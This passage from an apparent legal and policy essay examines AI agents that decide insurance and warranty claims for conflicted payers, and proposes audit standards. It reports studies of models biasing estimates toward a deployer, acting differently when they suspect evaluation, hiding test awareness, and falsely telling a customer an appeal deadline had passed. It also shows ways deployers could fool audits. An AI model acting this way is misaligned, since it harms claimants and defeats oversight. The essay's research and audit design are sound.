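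The biases were often small, and some of the tasks were artificial. Still, a model that skews an estimate to help a charity might also skew a decision to help a sick claimant. The deployer's interest is a reason to check for bias in the deployer's favour, but it does not prove that the agent is biased that way.

### Running the same claim again

Courts weigh an administrator's conflict of interest because they can rarely observe its motives. A single answer from an AI model can be just as hard to judge. In one of Betley and colleagues' transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the number of spots on all living giraffes after being told that an answer of 40 million or less would send money to a good cause. It began at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. A reader might suspect that the donation influenced the estimate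 but could not prove it from that answer alone. The researchers found the bias by collecting many answers and comparing them with answers to a prompt that reversed the rule.

A deployer can run a paired test, in which an AI agent decides the same claims twice and only the payer changes. No court could have had MetLife's staff decide Glenn's claim again without knowing who would pay. Chief Justice Roberts wanted evidence that the conflict had affected the denial, and a paired test could provide it for a whole class of claims. The availability of such evidence weakens the case for relying on the decider's position alone. If an agent makes the same decisions whoever pays, a court has less reason to hold the conflict against the deployer.

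However, a paired test would miss the bias in version B, which is equally strict no matter who pays. That bias would show up only on claims with known answers.

The test is also good evidence only if the model behaves in it as it does at work. In 96 per cent of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release. A model can consider this without changing what it does, but in its own audit, Anthropic connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. As cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

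A model's explanations may not reveal the problem. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

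Suppose that in ordinary use an agent refuses 44 per cent of borderline claims when its deployer pays and 40 per cent when somebody else does. If the agent drops the extra strictness when it suspects it is being tested, the deployer will measure 40 per cent in both cases and honestly report that it found no bias.

Some evidence suggests this could happen. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but it illustrates why a test of one version may not reliably predict how the next will behave. A deployer can also replace,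 overnight, the version that handles all its claims.

Test awareness does not always improve behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

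In a paired test, hiding the purpose may matter more than hiding the fact that it is a test. Adding a sentence to say that somebody else will pay could reveal the purpose. An insurer that handles both insured and self-funded plans could do better by taking real files and changing the payer in the field where it normally appears, because its agent already sees both kinds of claims. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses a related approach, starting from real past conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would respond.

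Realistic files reduce the problem but cannot guarantee that the agent treats them as real. A paired test that finds no bias should therefore lower the weight given to a conflict, though not always to zero, and the result should no longer count once the deployer changes the model or its instructions. A test that does find bias deserves more weight, although Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a model could also behave worse in a test than at work.

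### What is left of deference

Courts have less reason to defer to an insurer's expertise when a general-purpose model decides the claim. If the insurer rents its model from a developer, the claimant's lawyer may be able to rent the same one. The insurer's remaining advantage is its data on past claims. The insurer can measure its agent's accuracy, so a judge would not have to take the agent's expertise on trust. The models in *InsClaimBench* did much worse than human experts, and results like that would not justify much deference, though a purpose-built system might do better.

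Consent is an even weaker reason to defer to the agent. The washing-machine customer accepted a warranty, but she did not choose the agent or agree that its findings would be final. If the company added a sentence making them final, it would only be giving itself a discretionary clause.

The cost of a second decision changes the most with AI. In *Glenn*, the Supreme Court worried about how many cases might arise from 1.9 million denied health claims a year. Repeating the profit experiment would cost about three and a half cents a run, based on So's estimate. A claim file is much longer than the documents in that experiment, but even at 100 times the price, a second decision on all 1.9 million denials would cost about $6.5 million. At that price, it is hard to justify refusing a claimant any fresh decision on grounds of expense, though this doesn't mean judges should rehear every claim.

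When another decision is easy to get, either side could keep asking until it got the answer it wanted, much as Reliance did with its doctors in *Noga*. The process has to stop somewhere, and this is the best remaining argument for treating some decisions as final. But it supports stopping after a fair second decision rather than deferring to the first.

### Liability for how the company built the agent

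Riedl and Desai warn against treating human and software agents as equivalent, partly because software cannot owe anything. In their example, a human agent who may spend up to $100 on sending a document spends $150, and so owes the principal the extra $50. Kolt goes further, arguing that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

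The objection that a model has no money is weaker when the comparison is to insurance law rather than agency law, because bad-faith liability falls mainly on the insurer. In *Gruenberg*, the adjusters were not liable for bad faith. The model's lack of money therefore matters little if the deployer is liable for the choices that made the agent unfair.

Courts already examine some choices of this kind, such as State Farm's payout goals in *Zilisch* and the way United Behavioral Health wrote its guidelines in *Wit*. An instruction in an agent's prompt to hold payouts down would be the same type of evidence. A claimant would find it harder to object to the choice of version B, since the manager's notes would mention only accuracy and cost.

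Proving knowledge is a further obstacle, because *Anderson* requires proof that the insurer knew or recklessly disregarded that it had no reasonable basis for a denial. A deployer might truthfully say that it did not know its agent was biased, but *Anderson* does not protect an insurer that avoids information. By analogy, a company that could have tested its agent for a few hundred dollars and chose not to would have a weak excuse. If courts rejected this analogy, liability could discourage testing, because a company that found a bias would have created evidence against itself.

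The bias may also come from the developer, which usually has no contract with the claimant. Under *Gruenberg*'s reasoning, the developer would probably not be liable for breach of good faith. The deployer could still be liable for using the model, and could try to recover its losses from the developer under the contract between them. Both companies therefore have some reason to care about the bias, but the deployer may be unable to inspect the training that caused it.

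Delay is harder to fix. The lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx began in 2023 and had not reached trial by late 2026. An AI agent's deployer might have replaced the model several times in that period. If nobody kept the old version and its instructions, the parties could no longer rerun the disputed claims, and the claimant would lose her main advantage over someone whose claim a human decided.

### Where the company owes no loyalty

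Outside benefits and insurance, many people bound by an AI agent's decisions have no legal right to loyalty or equal consideration. The proposals for loyal AI agents would do little to change that.

A company's interest in an outcome is a reason for suspicion even if the company owes the customer no duty. If an AI agent leaves a customer's best photograph out of the summary it sends to a technician, the omission is more suspicious when the company would have to pay for the repair, whether that company is an insurer, a landlord or a shop.

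The duty matters more to what a court can do about it. When a customer sues over a warranty, the main question is whether her machine was faulty, and the company's motives are mostly irrelevant. In one respect she is better placed than Glenn was, because a court would normally decide that question for itself. The rule in *Glenn* corrects for the danger of deferring to a conflicted administrator, so a court that does not defer needs it less. But a lawsuit over a $500 machine may cost more than it is worth, so the company's decision is usually final in practice.

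She might also rely on the promise not to deprive the other party of a contract's benefits, which is part of every contract under *Comunale*. A company that deliberately set its agent to refuse valid claims would seem to break that promise. But she would probably recover only the price of the machine, not the larger damages available against insurers, unless legislators created a stronger remedy.

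Some people affected by an AI agent's decision have no entitlement to what they were denied. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm, for example, usually cannot claim that the employer owed her an interview. Discrimination law may help her, but the law on claims administrators depends on a plan or policy against which a court can check the decision.

### When one model decides everywhere

The analogy with human administrators also fails because many companies can use the same model. Two human examiners at different insurers may both be careless, but they will not usually misread the same letter in the same way, as two copies of one model might.

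*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that all used screening algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten, more than chance would predict. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Yet every applicant would have passed at least one of the vendor's algorithms.

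These algorithms scored online games and were not language models. A claimant, unlike a job applicant, also normally has only one insurer to ask, so shared errors matter most to her when she appeals. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical study, examines three objections to using one algorithm for every decision of a kind. It gives more weight to the objection that a variety of deciders provides better information, which is why a second reviewer is useful.

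A different company's model may not provide much variety. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. When one model graded another, it tended to accept wrong answers it would have given itself.

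In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a leading model and one with openly available weights was only 0.07.

The effect on appeals could be large. If two reviewers each get a share *p* of claims wrong, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the chance that the second repeats a mistake by the first is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). Suppose both get 20 per cent of claims wrong, and their errors on claims are as correlated as in that experiment. Out of 100 wrongful refusals that reach an appeal, the reviewer would uphold:

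| Second reviewer | Correlation | Wrongful refusals upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 20 |
| Open-weight model checking a leading model | 0.07 | 26 |
| Another model from the same family | 0.40 | 52 |
| Leading model from another company | 0.42 | 54 |
| Same model, giving identical answers | 1 | 100 |

Models' judgments may correlate differently on claims, and the open-weight models were less accurate, so they would add more mistakes of their own. Adding models helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges and did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

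People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, including the old GPT-4o, and cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A human reviewer could therefore catch mistakes that a more accurate second model would repeat.

Nobody has fully explained the overlap, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests, among other possibilities, that models share a tendency to read instructions too literally. That would be a serious problem in insurance, because if one model misread a doctor's letter as Reliance misread the one about Maria Pinto's "sedentary life style", a second model might misread it too.

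Some direct evidence suggests that a review by a different model helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one each by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

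A different model can also lose its independence if it sees the first decision. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools to check whether another agent had completed a task. They added a false note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note led judges to reverse up to 40 per cent of the verdicts they otherwise got right. In most of the two Claude judges' reversals, the model investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes that condemned good work misled the judges more often than notes that approved bad work.

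Federal rules already require the person who hears a benefits appeal to give the first decision no weight. A company cannot make a human reviewer forget that decision, but it can remove it from the file it gives to an AI model. It would also have to check the appeal letter for the decision, since people who appeal usually repeat it.

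## Draft standards, applied to one case

The nine proposed standards below adapt the law on conflicted administrators to AI agents that decide claims. No court or regulator has adopted them, and some go further than the cases they are based on.

1. Name the payer's interest.
2. Let only a decider with granted authority decide.
3. Give reasons that match the file.
4. Decide as if one party bore both sides' losses.
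5. Keep financial targets out of the agent's instructions and performance measures.
6. Penalise errors in both directions.
7. Send appeals to an independent reviewer.
8. Defer less where nobody has proved that the safeguards work.
9. Attach a cost to wrongful denials that reflects how few people challenge them.

Deployers would have to meet standards 1 to 7, while courts and legislators would apply 8 and 9.

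### Interest, authority and reasons

A judge can weigh a conflict under *Glenn* only after learning about it. The deployer should therefore state in writing who pays approved claims and who gains when the agent refuses one, including anyone who earns a share of the savings. Claimants and reviewers should receive this statement, and an auditor can compare it with the company's contracts. A company could satisfy the rule with a sentence too vague to help anyone, or route the savings through a subsidiary that the statement omits. The deployer could also tell the agent to disregard the interest, but would have to test that instruction, because a small but statistically significant effect remained in So and Imas's experiment.

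Under *Firestone* and *Cogdell*, courts defer to a decision only if the plan gives somebody discretion and that person uses it. By analogy, an AI agent should decide a warranty claim only if the warranty allows software to do so. If the warranty promises that a technician will decide, a technician has to decide. An auditor can check this by putting old claims with deliberately wrong recommendations into the technician's queue. A technician who accepts 19 of 20 wrong recommendations isn't really deciding. The company could avoid this requirement by rewriting the warranty to let software decide everything, which would be honest but would leave customers with less protection.

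The federal claims rules on eCFR require benefit plans to give the specific reasons for a denial and cite the plan terms it is based on. The reasons must also be consistent and logical. A Labor Department document on GovInfo quotes a 2011 ruling against Honda's disability plan, in which the court called the plan's reasons "shifting and inconsistent as well as illogical".

A language model can write a coherent letter whatever produced its decision, so an auditor has to test the stated reasons by changing the facts. Suppose an agent refuses a claim on the ground of misuse, citing a photograph of a cracked drum. The auditor swaps in a photograph of an undamaged drum and runs the claim again. If the agent still refuses, the crack was not the whole reason. *InsClaimBench* contains 3,405 pairs of claims that differ in this way. All six models tested did worst at establishing what had happened and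 what caused the loss, which they got right in only 70 to 76 per cent of cases. Warranty disputes often depend on what caused the damage. A company could defeat the check by having its agent list five weak reasons, so that removing any one would not change the decision and the auditor would have to remove all five.

### Losses, targets and errors

The court in *Crisci* judged an insurer by what the insurer would have done if it had borne the whole loss. The warranty already fixes what the company owes on a valid claim, so here the test mainly governs how much effort the company puts into a doubtful one.

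Suppose a technician's visit costs $60 and would settle whether the company owes a $500 refund. If the claim has a 30 per cent chance of being valid, refusing it without a visit costs the customer $150 on average. If the chance is 70 per cent, paying it without a visit costs the company $150 on average. The visit is worth $60 in both cases, and an agent that weighs the two losses equally will order visits equally often in each. An agent that sends technicians only to claims it would otherwise pay protects only the company. An auditor can count the visits, but this check works only if the agent estimates the odds honestly. A company could train its agent to put the chance at 5 per cent instead of 30, much as Security assumed that the jury would believe all of its psychiatrists.

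Federal rules forbid disability plans from basing pay or hiring on how likely someone is to support a denial, and the court in *Zilisch* let a jury consider payout goals. The equivalent for an AI agent is to keep savings targets out of its instructions, its training and the scores managers use to choose between versions. An auditor can delete the paragraph about the company's objectives from the agent's instructions and run the same claims again to see whether the decisions change.

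Reading the instructions is not enough, because harmless-sounding goals can have the same effect as a profit goal. In So's comparison of different goals, telling models to maximise efficiency or growth raised the share of dismissed risks by 9.7 points, slightly more than a profit goal did. In the main experiment, a profit goal still raised dismissals by 5.4 points when it was balanced by a statement of the costs of missing a hazard. An auditor would have more trouble catching a manager who sets no target but always picks the version that pays out the least.

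A blind review of a random sample of claims would reveal that manager's choice, as long as the auditor counts wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately. Standard 6, which comes from the safeguards in *Glenn*, would require separate counts.

A company that knows which claims are in the sample can cheat by changing only a few answers. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated that changing two answers out of 400 can hide a one-point gap between two groups of equal size. An auditor who secretly knew the agent's real answers to 20 of the 400 would, by their formula, have about a 10 per cent chance of catching the change. They propose making the company answer a much larger set of questions without learning which answers the auditor will use. They also describe a case, reported by Reuters in 2025, in which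 Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and deleted the ones those searches would find.

### Appeals, deference and penalties

Standard 7 extends the federal rule on benefits appeals to AI agents. The reviewer should not see the agent's first answer and preferably should not be another copy of the same model.

Even a separate copy of the same model may be better than no separate reviewer. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?*, Arslan (2026) simulated a hospital with too few beds, using the old model GPT-4o-mini. The audit flagged well under 1 per cent of decisions when the same call to the model made and audited each one, but between 7 and 62 per cent, depending on the rule it checked, when a separate call did the auditing. The additional flags are not necessarily accurate, but a reviewer that flags almost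 nothing cannot catch many problems.

Arslan also found that an overloaded auditor reviewed 66 per cent of cases instead of all of them, though it judged those it saw about as well as before. Putting the riskiest decisions first, including denials, raised the share to 92 per cent. A company could therefore weaken appeals by giving even a good reviewer too little time.

Customers also have to know that they can appeal. In a simulated insurance case in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 falsely told a customer that it was too late to appeal the denial of an MRI scan. The condition was labelled "instructed", so the case is not evidence that agents lie about appeals unprompted, but it is a good reason to print the deadline and address for appeals in a part of the letter that the agent cannot edit.

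A reviewer paid by the company may also go easy on it. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes comparing each auditor's new reports with its earlier ones to catch auditors who secretly cooperate with the company they audit.

Under *Glenn*, proven safeguards can reduce a conflict's weight to nothing. Standard 8 would go further by having a court decide the claim afresh unless the deployer produces test results for the version of the agent that decided it. The *Glenn* majority declined to create special burden-of-proof rules, but testing an AI agent is much cheaper than investigating a department of human examiners. Deployers would also know in advance what they had to prove, which answers Justice Kennedy's complaint about fairness to MetLife. A deployer might run 20 tests and show the court only the best result, so it should have to register each test before running it.

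Standard 9 comes from bad-faith law, but when few people sue, punitive damages within *Campbell*'s usual range are too small to remove the profit from wrongful denials. A legislature could instead let a regulator estimate the total number of wrongful denials from a random sample and charge the company for them. Without the sample, the penalty would depend on the company's own figures, and the company could make challenges look common by counting every telephone complaint as a challenge. The charge should cover only errors that reasonable testing would have caught, so that it doesn't push companies into paying invalid claims.

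### How to run a paired test

In a paired test, an agent may give different answers to the same claim even when nothing changes, so the number of decisions that change with the payer is a misleading measure.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented patient cases through a clinical agent ten times each, with identical inputs. The agent's decision differed between two runs of the same case 8.7 per cent of the time. The rate was 2.2 per cent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent. Turning off random sampling removed the variation in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but not in one that another company hosted.

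A real bias adds surprisingly little to this variation. Let *p* be the chance that the agent refuses a claim when the company pays, and *q* the chance when somebody else pays. The chance that the two runs disagree is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first two terms on the right are the disagreement expected from chance alone. The payer's influence adds only the last term, so a 10-point rise in the chance of refusal adds one point to the rate of disagreement. The direction of the changes is much more informative. If the payer makes no difference, about as many decisions should change from approval to refusal as from refusal to approval.

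Test awareness is another risk, especially when near-identical cases appear together. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on job applications, loans and emergency patients, varying the names to suggest different races. When the models ranked otherwise identical applications side by side, the result was a tie every time, even if the only difference was a hobby. When the models were asked afterwards what the request was for, 89 per cent of their answers identified it as a test of fairness or bias. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any racial difference they measured. None of their 36 planned comparisons found a reliable racial difference.

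They tested their method by planting biases of known size, and it reliably found the larger ones. An auditor of a claims agent could do the same by telling a copy of the agent to refuse a few extra claims. The auditor should also change one detail at a time. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency care, ran additional versions of 9,346 patient cases to separate the effects of different details. A claims agent might react to the word "insurer" rather than to who pays, so the auditor should try several outside payers.

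### The washing-machine company's agent

The numbers in this example are invented. The company takes 1,000 past warranty claims worth $500 each, and its agent decides each claim twice. In one run the record lists the company as the payer of refunds, and in the other it lists an outside insurer.

| | Refused when the insurer pays | Approved when the insurer pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when the company pays | 370 | 70 | 440 |
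| Approved when the company pays | 30 | 530 | 560 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The agent refuses 44 per cent of claims when the company pays and 40 per cent when the insurer does. The standard error of the 4-point difference is √(100 − 40²/1,000)/1,000, or about 1 point, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is 2.1 to 5.9 points. If the payer made no difference, the 100 changed decisions would split 70 to 30 or more unevenly less than once in 10,000 tests.

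The company then repeats the first run under identical conditions, and 92 decisions come out differently, 47 moving towards refusal and 45 towards approval. The number of changes in the paired test, 100, is therefore close to ordinary variation, and only their direction reveals the bias. With 200 claims and the same rates, the split would have been 14 to 6, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12 per cent of the time. A company that wants to avoid finding bias can therefore run a small test.

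To find out whether the extra refusals are mistakes, technicians decide the claims without seeing the agent's answers. They find 600 valid.

| | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays | 60 | 20 |
| The insurer pays | 32 | 32 |

When the company pays the claims, the agent refuses 28 more valid claims and 12 more invalid ones, which makes it slightly better at stopping invalid claims but much worse at approving valid ones. Customers with valid claims lose an extra $14,000, and the agent's errors now favour the company by three to one.

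### The majority, Roberts and Scalia

One of the 440 refused customers sues. A court would normally decide a warranty claim for itself, but suppose a statute requires judges to review these refusals as they review benefit denials under *Glenn*.

Under the majority's approach, the conflict already counts because the company pays the claims it approves. The paired test gives the conflict more weight because it shows that the company's interest affects some decisions. The customer could still lose if the agent considered all her evidence and answered her points, since for 900 of the 1,000 claims the decision was the same whoever paid. If the agent had also ignored her best photograph, she would probably win because of the two problems together.

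Chief Justice Roberts would require evidence that the conflict "actually motivated or influenced" the refusal of her claim. A higher refusal rate across 1,000 claims does not prove that. It also would not be enough that the agent refused her claim in one run and approved it in the other, because decisions also change by chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that measuring an effect on a single case requires repeated runs.

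Suppose the agent decides her claim 100 times with each payer, and refuses it 62 times when the company pays and 41 times when the insurer does. The difference is 21 points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 7 to 35, so the company's interest very probably made a refusal more likely. But if that interest never turns a refusal into an approval, about two-thirds of the 62 refusals would have happened anyway. Roberts did not say whether making a refusal more likely counts as influence. If a court required proof that the interest more likely than not caused the refusal, the agent would have to refuse her claim more than twice as often when the company pays.

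Justice Scalia would look for an unreasonable decision or an improper motive. Judging by the agent's repeated runs, her claim seems close, so refusing it may well be reasonable. The agent has no selfish motive, and if the company learned of the bias only after she sued, she would probably lose. Her case would be much stronger if managers had already seen the test results and kept using the agent, because a judge could infer that they wanted the savings. Scalia's dissent, which FindLaw reproduces, also treats a decision made "without knowledge of or inquiry into the relevant circumstances" as an abuse of discretion, which might cover an agent that never opened her photographs.

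### What engineers, courts and legislators could do

An engineer with access to the agent could already test whether its reasons match the file, whether it orders inspections evenly, whether a financial goal changes its decisions and whether its errors favour one side. They could also measure how often a second reviewer repeats the agent's mistakes. Most of these tests need claims with reliable answers, so somebody has to pay technicians or other experts to produce those answers.

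Courts would have to decide whether a policy or warranty lets software make the decision, whether the company fully disclosed its interest, and how much a 4-point difference should matter. In ERISA cases, judges could already give untested safeguards little credit, since under *Glenn* they consider what an administrator has done to prevent bias. Standard 8 would go further and require a fresh decision just because the administrator had not tested its agent, but lower courts could not do that while *Glenn* keeps deferential review for conflicted administrators.

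Applying the standards to the washing-machine company would mostly take legislation. A legislature would have to require disclosure and independent appeals, give auditors access to the agent, and set penalties based on the estimated number of wrongful refusals. It would also have to make companies keep each version of an agent and its instructions until the deadline for suing has passed.
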